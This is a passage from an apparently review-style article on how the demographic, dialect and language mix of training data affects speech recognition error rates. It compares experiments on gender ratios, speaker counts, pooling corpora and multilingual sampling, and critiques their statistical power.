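| Whisper before fine-tuning | 11.69% | 9.07% | 10.26% |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% | 8.45% |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% | 8.88% |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% | 8.24% |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% | 9.59% |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% | 8.72% |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% | 8.72% |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% | 9.12% |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% | 7.58% |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% | 9.91% |
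| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% | 9.95% |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% | 8.56% |

The overall WER is lowest at 70% women, and ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that about 60–70% gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their results don't support such an optimum. If 70% were the best ratio, 60% and 80% should be nearly as good, but the WERs at those ratios are 9.12% and 9.91%. Going from 70% to 80% replaced about 267 men's recordings with women's and made the model worse for women as well as men.

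Across the eleven sets, women's WER has almost no correlation with women's share (0.07). Men's WER rises slightly as men's share falls (a correlation of 0.36, which could easily be chance with eleven points). Women's and men's WERs mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.59, whereas they should tend to move in opposite directions if the ratio were driving the results. Some models seem to have turned out better than others for both groups. ElGhazaly and colleagues give one result per ratio, apparently from a single run, without confidence intervals, so the lowest WER among the eleven may be lowest only by chance.

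They looked for other explanations, but the difficulty of the text and its similarity to the test set hardly varied between the training sets. They suggest that balanced sets cover a wider range of pitch. That may be true, but pitch coverage changes gradually with the ratio, so it can't explain a jump of more than two points between neighbouring sets.

The WER gap is an even worse guide here, because it is smallest, at 0.06 points, for the model fine-tuned on no women. Fine-tuning on men alone lowered women's WER from 11.69% to 8.48%, while men's fell only from 9.07% to 8.42%. Whisper had already learned from many women in pre-training, so it probably learned something else from the men's recordings, such as the style of audiobooks and their transcripts.

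### Changing the pre-training mix

Pre-training uses far more speech than fine-tuning, so a group's absence from pre-training might do more damage. Boito, Besacier and colleagues tested this in French in *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022), using wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from untranscribed speech. They pre-trained one network on 1,041 hours of women's speech and another on 1,006 hours of men's, and compared them with an existing network pre-trained on 1,096 hours of both (47% men, 53% women). They then trained recognisers on the same 68 hours of transcribed French TED talks, half of them by women.

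They used each network in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned the whole network. In the other, feature extraction, they froze the network and trained a separate recogniser on its output.

| Pre-training speech | Fine-tuned: men | Fine-tuned: women | Frozen: men | Frozen: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 20.9% | 17.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% |
| Men only | 21.0% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 23.4% |
| Balanced | 15.3% | 13.0% | 25.9% | 22.9% |

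The balanced network is far better for both genders when the networks are fine-tuned, but the differences almost disappear when they are frozen. Each gender then has its lowest WER with the network pre-trained on its own speech, but the balanced network's WER is at most 0.6 points higher, and the 95% confidence interval for its overall WER is 1.5 points wide.

After fine-tuning, women's WER was 4.7 points higher with the women-only network than with the balanced one, although the women-only network had learned from 1,041 hours of women's speech and the balanced one from about 576. A shortage of women's speech can't explain this gap, so the result isn't a case for giving each gender its fair share of the data. Boito and colleagues suggest that pre-training on both genders gives a better starting point for fine-tuning on both, and that each gender's speech helps the recogniser with the other's.

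The networks also differed in training length. The single-gender ones stopped after 125,000 updates because training became unstable, while the balanced one ran for 200,000. Two networks of the same size, pre-trained on 2,933 and 7,739 hours with 500,000 updates each, did about as well as the balanced one, although the first one's training data was 62% men and 35% women. So the three networks with long training did well and the two with short training did badly, whatever their gender mix. Boito and colleagues consider the networks comparable because the single-gender ones had already reached a lower loss on the same validation data. The frozen results partly support them, since a badly undertrained network should also produce poor features.

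The recordings also differed. About two-fifths of the speech in each single-gender set came from radio, whereas the balanced network probably learned from audiobooks alone, because its total amount of speech and its split between men and women exactly match those of the corpus's audiobooks. The test set had only ten speakers, six men and four women. The men had higher WERs in every condition, even with men-only pre-training, whereas women usually had higher WERs in Garnerin and colleagues' LibriSpeech experiments. Such contradictions are common. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which recognisers perform worse for women, studies in which they perform better, and studies that find both, depending on the subgroup.

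Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Don't speak too fast*, ran a smaller experiment with better controls. They pre-trained two kinds of network on 100 hours of LibriSpeech at seven gender ratios, with at least three random sets of recordings for each ratio. They then froze the networks and tested them on several tasks. The closest to speech recognition was identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. Networks pre-trained on a single gender usually did worst. For one of the two kinds, phoneme recognition got rapidly worse for women as men's share rose, and for men as women's share rose. But including 10–20% of the missing gender was enough to close the difference, and networks pre-trained on that mix could match those pre-trained on balanced data. The models got about half of all phonemes wrong, so the exact percentages may not apply to a modern recogniser.

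### More speakers or more equal groups?

If the choice of individuals matters so much, recruiting more of them may be better than balancing the groups. *Some voices are too common* by Maison and Estève (2023) examines this with the French part of Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud online. Ten volunteers supplied a quarter of the training recordings. Men supplied 62% of the recordings and women 11%, and the rest had another gender label or none.

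Maison and Estève fine-tuned a wav2vec 2.0 network on many sets of recordings, each with exactly 50,000 recordings, or about 71 hours. In the table, "standard" means the accent that volunteers labelled "French of France".

| Training set | Speakers | Women | Men | Standard accent | Other accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 5,275 | 16.3% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Women only | 598 | 16.9% | 15.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
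| Men only | 598 | 17.7% | 14.7% | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Half women, half men | 598 | 17.0% | 14.6% | 13.0% | 18.6% |
| Standard accent only | 432 | 17.4% | 15.1% | 12.8% | 19.5% |
| Other accents only | 432 | 17.8% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 17.6% |
| Half and half by accent | 432 | 17.3% | 14.9% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Equal shares by gender, age and accent | 1,079 | 16.1% | 14.3% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

The women-only set gave a WER of 16.9% on women's speech, worse than the 16.3% from a random sample dominated by men. No single-gender or single-accent set beat the random sample on its own group. Maison and Estève conclude that maximising the number of speakers, rather than demographic diversity, produces the fairest training set.

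They also tested the number of speakers directly, with sets of 50,000 recordings from 2, 10, 100, 1,000 and 6,756 people. The WER fell as the number of speakers rose, reaching 13.4% with all 6,756, compared with 13.7% for the random samples. A set with one recording from each of the 6,756 speakers did about as well as sets seven times its size from a few people.

Their results don't fully support their advice. The random sample had about nine times as many speakers as the women-only set, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of speaker count from that of gender. Among sets with the same number of speakers, group membership did make a difference. Women's WER was 0.8 points lower with the women-only set than with the men-only set, and speakers with other accents gained 1.9 points from training on speech from their own group. An even split achieved all but 0.1 points of the gain for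 women and all but 0.4 points of the gain for speakers with other accents.

Sets with fewer speakers generally did worse, but the set with equal shares by gender, age and accent matched the random sample for most groups with a fifth as many speakers. It did slightly better on women and on other accents, though not significantly. Maison and Estève take this as evidence that diversity doesn't reduce bias, but the balanced mix may have made up for having fewer speakers, which is another reason to doubt their conclusion. A set with 1,285 speakers and a similar variety of ages, but no balancing by gender or accent, had error rates of 17.2% for women and 18.5% for speakers with other accents.

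Age had little consistent effect. The WER for speakers in their thirties and forties was 14.5% after fine-tuning on their own age group and 13.8% after fine-tuning on nearly the same number of teenagers and people in their twenties. For people over fifty, it was 14.5% after fine-tuning on their own age group and 13.5% after fine-tuning on people in their thirties and forties, but the over-fifty training set had only 510 speakers, compared with 1,280 in the younger one. The experiment provides no evidence about children, whose voices differ far more from adults'.

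Other studies confirm that more speakers help when the hours are fixed, and that the benefit levels off. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) studied self-training, in which a recogniser transcribes unlabelled speech and then learns from its own transcripts. They kept women at about half of the speakers, so gender balance can't explain their results. With ten hours of transcribed speech and about 108 hours of unlabelled speech from 260 people, the WER was 28.3% when the transcribed speech came from 24 speakers, 23.2% with 120 and 23.0% with 251. With 50 hours of transcribed speech, going from 120 speakers to 251 lowered the WER only from 14.4% to 14.0%.

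The gain may also depend on how similar the test recordings are to the training data. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), researchers trained recognisers on artificial children's voices, varying the number of voices from 5 to 80 while keeping the number of utterances at about 16,000. The number of voices made no clear difference on the corpus that had supplied the texts, where the WER stayed between 17.0% and 17.9%. On a different corpus of children's speech, the WER fell from 22.6% with 5 voices to 20.8% with 40, and 80 voices brought no further gain.

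Variety can even matter more than exact balance when the speakers stay the same. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) altered the pitch of training recordings to make up for a shortage of women. One method switched voices to the opposite gender and produced a 50–50 mix. Another altered them at random, sometimes within the same gender, and produced a 40–60 mix. The random method gave lower WERs for both women and men.

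### Accents and dialects

Accent is a harder test than gender because accent groups can differ in pronunciation and vocabulary. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual network on small sets of English, Spanish or Mandarin speech and tested it on accents absent from those sets. They trained three models for each condition and measured character error rate.

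With five hours of American English, the error on non-native accents was 17.3% when five people recorded an hour each and 15.7% when fifteen people recorded twenty minutes each. It fell from 7.8% to 7.2% for Spanish, and from 60.3% to 39.9% for Mandarin, which had only two and a half hours in total. As one American's recordings grew to 40 hours, the model kept improving on American speech, but its error on non-native accents stayed at about 20%.

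Yong and colleagues then replaced up to four of twenty American speakers with people from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, keeping the hours constant. This brought minimal benefit, and they advise developers to recruit more speakers before worrying about accents. The test was mild, though, because they replaced few speakers and the newcomers were native English speakers, while the test speakers' first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. It doesn't show whether training on recordings of Hindi speakers would help Hindi speakers.

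Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of including a group's own speech in the training set, using Irish, which has three main dialects and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, they fine-tuned a recogniser on 11 hours of each dialect, then left one dialect out and raised the other two to 16 hours each. Every set also had five hours of non-native speech, for a total of about 37 hours.

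| Training set | Ulster speakers | Connacht speakers | Munster speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three dialects | 39.7% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
| Without Ulster | 52.7% | 36.0% | 33.0% |
| Without Connacht | 40.5% | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Without Munster | 40.5% | 38.1% | 46.2% |

Leaving a dialect out of the training set raised its speakers' error rate by 13 points for Ulster and 12 for Munster, but only 5 for Connacht. Connacht lies between the other two, and its speakers seem to benefit from the training data for both. The relative increases were 33% for Ulster and 35% for Munster, similar to the increase for women in LibriSpeech when the training set changed from all women to all men.

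With 11 hours of each dialect in the training set, Ulster speakers still had a WER 5.5 points higher than the others. Lonergan and colleagues propose collecting more Ulster speech than a balanced mix would require, but their results suggest that a modest increase may not be enough. When they left out Munster speech and used 16 hours of Ulster speech instead of 11, the WER for Ulster speakers was slightly higher, at 40.5%. Either the Munster speech had been helping Ulster speakers about as much as the extra Ulster speech did, or both effects were small. The test set was only two and a half hours long, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

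### Are the labels the problem?

Alonzo-Canul, Lecouteux and Portet (2025) argue in *Vers l’apprentissage de modèles auto-supervisés de reconnaissance automatique de la parole* that the gender and accent labels used to balance training data often don't sort voices into useful groups. A label such as "women" covers people of different ages and accents, while combining labels soon produces groups too small for training. In the English part of Common Voice, volunteers describe their accents in their own words, so there are no consistent categories. The labelled groups also overlap in sound, since young men's voices are more like young women's than like older men's. Collecting labels is expensive and raises privacy concerns.

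Their alternative uses a clustering program to divide the training set into two to eight clusters by acoustic measurements alone, and they fine-tune a recogniser on one cluster at a time. The best recogniser used 73% of the data and had a WER of 20.3%, compared with 19.7% for one fine-tuned on the full training set. It was slightly worse for women and men but better for four groups, including people whose gender label was "other", whose WER fell from 28.5% to 25.3%.

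The improvements are less impressive than they look because the test sets seem to be small. Every WER that Alonzo-Canul and colleagues report for the "other" group corresponds to a whole number of errors in 288 words. If the test set is that size, the fall from 28.5% to 25.3% means nine fewer errors. The figures for people in their eighties are consistent with a test set of 30 words.

They also compared clusters with random subsets, which is closer to a fixed-size experiment. Models trained on clusters with 52–54% of the data had WERs of 21.0–21.2%, against 24.0% for a random half. That difference is large, but a random third gave a lower WER (23.7%) than the random half, so the training runs themselves may have varied a lot.

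Sound-based clusters may well be better units for choosing training data, but developers would still need demographic labels on the test set to tell which people the recogniser works badly for.

### What a fixed-size swap can measure

As with any change of allocation, a fall in women's WER shows only that women's recordings helped women more than the men's recordings they replaced. If women's and men's recordings are equally useful to women, women's WER won't change, even if every recording helps a great deal. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the shared-data term stays constant because the total is fixed, so only the own-data term can change.

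Such results are of little use to a developer who would have to discard recordings to balance an existing collection. Garnerin and colleagues' mixed training sets left out 30% of the available books, and the models trained on them had WERs 1.8 to 2.4 times the 4.2% WER of the model trained on all the books. Their experiment does not support discarding men's recordings to achieve balance.

A flat result can also come from a test that is too small. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of test speakers needed in each group to detect a difference between two groups:

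n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in WER, σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and the two z values depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed effect the researcher accepts. With conventional z values, a standard deviation of 15 points and a difference of 10 points, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. Because the difference is squared, detecting a 1-point gap would take about 3,500 per group. Audiobook readers probably vary less, but even with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting the 1.3-point gap in Garnerin and colleagues' 70% set would take about 230 women and 230 men. Their study had 40 readers in total, ElGhazaly and colleagues had 33, and Boito and colleagues had ten.

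Herron and colleagues point out that more recordings from the same people don't solve this, because one person's recordings aren't independent of each other. Garnerin and colleagues treated the 87 test books as separate observations in their significance tests, although 40 people read them, which makes differences look more certain than they are. But they also compared models as if each had transcribed different books, which is a less sensitive test than measuring the change on each book.

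These experiments also need several training sets per ratio. The three balanced LibriSpeech sets, each a different random selection of readers, had WERs of 10.2%, 9.31% and 7.65%, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With that much variation, the same formula implies about 26 training sets per ratio to detect a 1-point effect on overall WER. Three sets are too few to estimate that number precisely, and keeping most readers the same across ratios would reduce it, but none of these experiments came close to 26. Meng and colleagues repeated the selection most systematically, with three draws for most ratios. The experiments can detect the damage from leaving a group out completely, which was 4 points for women in LibriSpeech and 12 or 13 for two of the Irish dialects, but not whether a share of 40%, 50% or 60% is best.

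## Experiments that pool corpora, dialects and languages

Pooling experiments compare one model trained on all the speech available with separate models for each corpus, dialect or language. They come closer to showing what a group gains when the developer keeps every recording, which fixed-size experiments can't show.

### Seven English corpora in one model

In *SpeechStew*, Chan, Park and colleagues at Google (2021) report some of the largest gains from pooling. They mixed seven English corpora, about 5,100 hours in total, without reweighting or upsampling. They trained a 100-million-parameter network on the mix and compared it with networks of the same design, each trained on one corpus.

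| Test set | Hours in its own corpus | WER, own corpus only | WER, all seven pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal (newspaper text read aloud) | 80 | 28.2% | 1.3% |
| AMI (meetings, headset microphones) | 100 | 26.1% | 9.0% |
| TED talks | 450 | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks, clean) | 960 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 1,500 | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 2,000 | 5.6% | 4.7% |

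The smallest corpora gained most from pooling. A network trained only on the 80 hours of Wall Street Journal recordings has to learn how English sounds and is spelled from them, but with 100 million parameters it can easily memorise them instead. Pooling gives it 64 times as much speech and LibriSpeech's network only about five times as much, so the shared term in Rolf and colleagues' formula falls much further for the Wall Street Journal. Common Voice gained more than LibriSpeech despite being larger, so corpus size doesn't fully explain the gains.

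Weak baselines exaggerate the biggest gains. Chan and colleagues list an earlier model trained only on the Wall Street Journal that reached 9.3%, and another that reached 2.9% with the help of a separate language model, which scores how plausible a piece of text is. For AMI, an earlier single-corpus system with a language model reached 17.5%. The pooled model beats all three without using a language model. However, a fairer estimate of its gain on the Wall Street Journal is 8 points rather than 27, using the 9.3% model as the baseline.

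The Wall Street Journal corpus supplied only 1.6% of the pooled hours but had the lowest WER in the table. Its small share of the data did little harm to recognition accuracy, probably because clean, read English has much in common with the rest of the pool.

This doesn't show that pooling would do the same for a scarce group of speakers. The seven corpora differ in microphone, room, topic and style of speech. Women or speakers with a particular accent may appear in any of them, and Chan and colleagues don't report WER by group. They also didn't train on a reweighted mix. Their results show that pooling beats separate training, but a mix that gave AMI 10% of the draws instead of 2% might have done even better on meetings.

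Averages can also hide negative transfer. *Large-Scale Mixed-Bandwidth Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Mac, Cui and colleagues, 2019) pooled 1,150 hours of ordinary recordings with 2,300 hours of telephone speech, which lacks the higher frequencies. The average WER on four sets of ordinary recordings hardly changed, rising from 17.2% to 17.6%. But WER fell from 14.9% to 13.0% on a help-desk set and rose from 9.1% to 12.2% on one set of hospitality recordings.

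### Pool first, then fine-tune

A developer can also train on the pool first and then fine-tune on data from the target group. Chan and colleagues tried this with CHiME-6, which has about 40 hours of conversations recorded in people's homes with distant microphones. The pool contained none of these recordings.

| Training of the 100-million-parameter model | WER on CHiME-6 |
|---|---|
| CHiME-6 only | 66.7% |
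| Seven pooled corpora, without CHiME-6 | 57.2% |
| Seven pooled corpora, then CHiME-6 | 40.6% |

Training on thousands of hours of other speech worked better than training on the 40 hours of CHiME-6, and training on the other speech first and then fine-tuning on CHiME-6 worked far better than either. The fine-tuned model reached its best result after 4,000 steps, while the model trained on CHiME-6 alone needed 60,000. Fewer steps mean fewer passes over the small corpus, which leave less opportunity to memorise it. A pooled and fine-tuned model with a billion parameters reached a word error rate of 38.9%, whereas Chan and colleagues could not get a model of that size to learn anything useful from CHiME-6 alone.

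Fine-tuning is an extreme form of weighting by schedule. CHiME-6 made up none of the training data for the first 100,000 steps and all of it for the last 4,000. The experiment leaves out the obvious comparison of adding CHiME-6 to the pool from the start, where it would have made up less than 1% of the hours. The paper also doesn't report how fine-tuning changed the WER on the original seven corpora. Experiments on dialects have tested both.

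### One model for all dialects, or one for each?

The largest of these experiments used about 40,000 hours of Google voice search queries in seven dialects of English. In *Multi-Dialect Speech Recognition with a Single Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, Li, Sainath and colleagues (2017) first trained one model on the pooled data. They then made a copy for each dialect and continued training it on that dialect alone. They also trained a separate model on the pooled data, with a label for the speaker's dialect as an extra input.

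| Dialect | Share of training data | Pooled | Pooled, then own dialect | Pooled with dialect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| India | 24% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Britain | 14% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| South Africa | 7% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Australia | 7% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Nigeria and Ghana | 6% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 31.3% |
| Kenya | 4% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 17.4% |

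Fine-tuning on each dialect separately lowered the WER for six of the seven and left the other unchanged. A similar number of extra steps on the pooled data brought no improvement, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. This agrees with earlier research, which *Occam's Adaptation* (Grace and Bastani, 2018) summarises as showing that a model for each dialect beats a single model with no information about dialect when the corpus is large.

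But scarce data for the small dialects doesn't seem to be the pooled model's main problem. If it were, fine-tuning a separate model for each dialect should have helped speakers from Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana most. Their results improved by 0.2 points or not at all, while results improved by 0.9 points for Americans, who had 39% of the data, and by 2.1 for Indians. The smallest dialects may have had too little speech for fine-tuning to help. For the larger ones, a more likely explanation than scarcity is that training on some dialects made the pooled model worse at others.

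Almajai (2026), in *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task*, supplies the comparison that Chan and colleagues left out. The task covered Arabic from eight countries, with 1,600 training recordings from each, so the pool was balanced from the start. Almajai left Whisper's own parameters fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. For two countries there are results for all three approaches:

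| Training of the adapter | WER, Mauritania | WER, Algeria |
|---|---|---|
| One country only | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| All eight pooled | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| All eight pooled, then one country | 73.3% | 66.6% |

The recordings are noisy and lack high frequencies, which helps explain the high error rates. Pooling gave lower error rates than separate training, and fine-tuning after pooling gave the lowest. Fine-tuning lowered the WER by 1.9 points on average across all eight countries. Continuing the pooled training for the same number of steps changed it by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from specialising.

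However, each country's adapter raised the WER for the other seven countries by 1.4 points on average, so a system with eight adapters needs a way to choose the right one. Almajai trained a simple classifier to predict the country from the audio. It was right 65% of the time, and choosing adapters this way kept 0.8 points of the 1.9-point gain.

Other recent comparisons found smaller differences between pooled and dialect-specific models. In *GLoRIA*, Mehralian, Farasyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Dutch recogniser on dialects from Belgium, the southern Netherlands and French Flanders. The pooled model averaged a WER of 33.8% over the five regions in the training set. The dialect-specific models averaged 34.6%, even when counting only the lowest WER that any of them achieved in each region. The pooled model did better in three regions and slightly worse in two.

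Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, conclude that pooled and dialect-specific models perform comparably, but this is weak evidence for pooling. The pooled model was 8.4% worse on average (they don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points), and the average WER across their models and test sets was above 80%. They also capped each dialect at 20 hours, discarding 365 of the 385 hours of Egyptian speech. Their pool was therefore close to balanced, so the study can't show how well pooling in natural proportions would have worked.

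### Giving the model a dialect label

In the voice-search experiment, adding a dialect label to the pooled model lowered the WER by 1.4 to 2.7 points. This single model did better on all seven dialects than seven separately fine-tuned models. The label is a list of numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position for that dialect. Every layer receives the label and can adjust its output to the dialect, while most parameters are shared by all speakers.

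For example, a dialect label lets the pooled model keep both British and American spellings, which reweighting could not have done. Without a label, the model wrote both "color" and "colour" for British speakers. With the British label in the part of the network that produces text, it wrote only "colour". When the researchers supplied the American label instead, it switched every instance to "color".

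Wrong dialect labels did the most harm to Indian speakers. For the two smallest dialects, Kenyan and Nigerian-Ghanaian, the label made little difference, and the South African label worked slightly better than the correct one. For these speakers, the model apparently relied mostly on what the dialects share. It seems to have learned strong dialect-specific adjustments only where it had enough data.

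Dialect labels aren't always available when someone uses the system. Li, Sainath and colleagues also trained a version that received no label but had to output the dialect's name after each transcript. Its WER was 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than the plain pooled model's for every dialect. Outputting the dialect first was less effective, because a wrong guess then affected the words that followed.

Mehralian and colleagues used the coordinates of each interview instead of a dialect name. Their model passes these coordinates to small networks that control how strongly each of 128 adjustments applies in a given layer. This lowered the average WER in the five training regions from 33.8% to 31.0%. WER fell most in French Flanders, where the plain pooled model had its highest error rate, from 46.0% to 40.8%.

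The model also did better than plain pooling in three of four regions with no training data. In the fourth, Limburg, the WER rose from 48.4% to 49.4%, and a simpler way of supplying the coordinates raised it to 52.3%. Supplying a location can make recognition worse when the place lies outside the area that the training data cover.

### One model for many languages

Languages have less in common than dialects do, so pooling them is a harder test, but early results were strongly positive. In *Multilingual Speech Recognition With A Single End-To-End Model*, Toshniwal, Sainath and colleagues (2017) trained one model on nine Indian languages whose scripts hardly overlap. It achieved a 21% relative improvement over separate models for each language, and adding a language label improved results by a further 7%.

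Pratap, Sriram and colleagues (2020), in *Massively Multilingual ASR*, pooled 51 languages with between 100 and 1,100 hours each. The average WER was 20.9% lower in relative terms than with one model per language. Adding a language label increased the reduction to 23%, and using separate output sections for clusters of languages increased it to 28.8%. Tjandra, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Massively Multilingual ASR on 70 Languages*, found average reductions of 13.9% to 15.6%.

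In *WaxalNet*, however, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) got worse results from pooling when they fine-tuned a version of Omnilingual on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Separate models for each language had an average WER of 31.5%, and one pooled model had 32.5%. The pooled model was significantly worse for 11 languages and better for two.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Omnilingual's pre-training had already covered all 19 languages, so even the "separate" models had learned from many other people's speech. Olufemi and colleagues were therefore comparing two ways to finish training a pooled model, whereas the older studies compared pooled models with models that had learned from one language.

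Some of the loss might also have come from too little training. Each model trained for 5,000 steps, which gave the pooled model about one pass over its data and the separate models 10 to 70. Quadrupling the pooled model's training reduced the average loss only from 1.0 to 0.7 points. The WER fell from 40.5% to 36.7% for Tigrinya, one of the languages with more data, but rose by about two points for Acholi and Masaaba, which had less. Each model was trained only once, so differences for single languages may be partly due to chance.

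Pooling only related languages didn't reliably help. It raised the average WER by 0.8 points for six Bantu languages and 1.2 points for three Kwa languages, but lowered it by 0.3 points for Amharic and Tigrinya, which are both Semitic.

A pooled model may also transcribe speech as the wrong language. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023), which introduced MMS, increasing the number of languages in one model from 61 to 1,107 raised the average character error rate on the original 61 by 5.1 points, mainly because the model confused languages with each other. When each language had some parameters of its own, the increase was only 0.4 points.

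A language label reduces the same kind of error. *Omnilingual ASR* describes a model that received the language and script for a random half of its training recordings. On Common Voice, its character error rate was 11.8% without the label and 7.9% with it. On the corpus of eight languages with plenty of data, the label made no difference.

A model that had always received the language label in training had an error rate of 6.9% on Common Voice with the label, but 45.1% without it. Developers who can't be sure of knowing each user's language should therefore leave out some labels at random during training.

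Language labels seem to help slightly more when speech data is scarce. *From Monolingual to Multilingual* (2026) compares models of seven South African languages with and without labels for the language being spoken. The labels lowered the average WER by 1.9 points with five hours of speech per language and by 1.5 points with ten.

### Choosing the sampling exponent

Most developers of multilingual systems use the power rule and have to choose its exponent. Lower values favour languages with little data. Developers can try several values, as the Omnilingual developers did, but the best value depends on how they average the results.

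When those developers averaged character error rates over 15 groupings of languages, equal shares did best, at 10.8%, compared with 12.3% for the compromise they eventually chose. When they averaged over six corpora, the compromise did slightly better, at 14.45% against 14.55%. The corpus that covers over a thousand languages dominates the first average but is only one of six corpora in the second.

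The compromise gave languages with little data much of the available benefit. Compared with natural proportions, it lowered the average error on languages with under 10 hours of data from 26.4% to 23.1%. On the eight languages with plenty of data, the error rose only from 3.2% to 3.3%.

Most of this benefit did not require strong upsampling of scarce languages. With an exponent of 0.5 for corpora and a mild 0.75 for languages, the error on scarce languages was already down to 23.8%. Reducing the language exponent to 0.25 lowered it by only another 0.7 points. Adjusting the balance between corpora may therefore be more useful than adjusting only the balance between languages.

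Equal shares are easier to justify with few languages, because equalising hundreds would require far more repetition. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026), a recogniser for four languages of Singapore, repeats recordings until every language has the same share. Its developers rejected the power rule because results are sensitive to the exponent and the rule doesn't guarantee equality. Malay made up less than 8% of their recordings, so raising it to a quarter means drawing each Malay recording a little over three times as often as before.

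Longer training can restore some of the accuracy that large languages lose to upsampling. In *Anuvani-LID* (2026), a system that identifies which Indian language someone is speaking but doesn't transcribe it, a second pass over the upsampled data recovered more than half of the accuracy that the largest languages had lost to upsampling in the first pass. The two smallest languages gained more from the second pass than the eight largest did. The recovery suggests that part of the loss occurred because the model had not yet trained on enough of the large languages' recordings, but transcription is a harder task and may behave differently.

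### How model size changes the trade-off

If languages harm each other because they compete for limited capacity, a larger model should help. Li, Pang and colleagues (2021) note in *Scaling End-to-End Models for Large-Scale Multilingual ASR* that pooling commonly hurts languages with plenty of data. However, their pooled model with 500 million parameters already outperformed single-language models, and versions with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters improved further.

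*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition* (2020) reports a similar effect in fine-tuning. With a larger network, a model fine-tuned on all its languages together had an average character error rate of 23.7%, close to the 23.2% of models fine-tuned on one language each. The extra capacity especially helped languages with plenty of data.

A larger model can more than offset the errors that moderate upsampling adds for well-supplied languages. In Omnilingual, the compromise exponents raised error for the eight well-supplied languages by about 0.1 points, while going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters lowered it from 3.1% to 2.7%. A developer who can train a larger model can therefore give scarce languages more weight without making recognition worse for anyone than it was with the smaller model.

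Size doesn't remove the advantage of fine-tuning, however. The Omnilingual developers took 11 languages with 5 to 10 hours of transcribed speech each and compared three ways to train on them. Every model started from Omnilingual's multilingual pre-training. The table gives the average character error rate over the 11 languages:

| Parameters | All languages pooled | All languages pooled, then one language | One language only |
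|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 20.0% | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| 1 billion | 16.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.2% | 9.8% | 8.6% |

The gap between the pooled model and the better of the other two shrinks from 9.7 to 5.6 points as the models grow, but is still large. The pooled models were trained on a mix that already favoured scarce languages, so moderate upsampling did not achieve as much as a final phase of training on the target language. Part of the gap probably comes from confusion between languages, since a pooled model without a language label can produce the wrong script, while a model fine-tuned on one language is much less likely to.

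Training on all speakers' pooled transcribed speech before fine-tuning helped the smallest model but not the largest. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models in the last column trained for 30,000 steps, while those in the middle column fine-tuned for 5,000. Still, a large network may already have learned most of what it needs from other languages during pre-training. The developers recommend fine-tuning from the pooled recogniser for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters.

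A much larger pooled model, with a 7-billion-parameter speech encoder and a more powerful text decoder, averaged 11.7% on the same 11 languages. But the 300-million-parameter models that had been through both phases did better on six of them.

Pre-training can also bias a larger model. The billion-parameter version of SpeechStew was pre-trained on 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, almost 12 times as much speech as the pool. Its WER was lower than the smaller version's on clean audiobooks (1.7% versus 2.0%), but higher on one set of telephone calls (10.6% versus 8.3%). Chan and colleagues suggest that the audiobooks may have biased the network towards that kind of speech. The smaller version had no such pre-training, so the experiment can't separate this bias from the effect of size.

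## Experiments that add speech from one group

Experiments that pool speech from several groups rarely show which group's recordings improved recognition for which speakers. Adding recordings from one group to an otherwise unchanged training set makes this clearer, and the largest experiments of this kind concern people with speech disorders. Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, can all make speech slurred, strained or very quiet. Ordinary training sets contain little such speech.

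### A thousand hours of disordered speech

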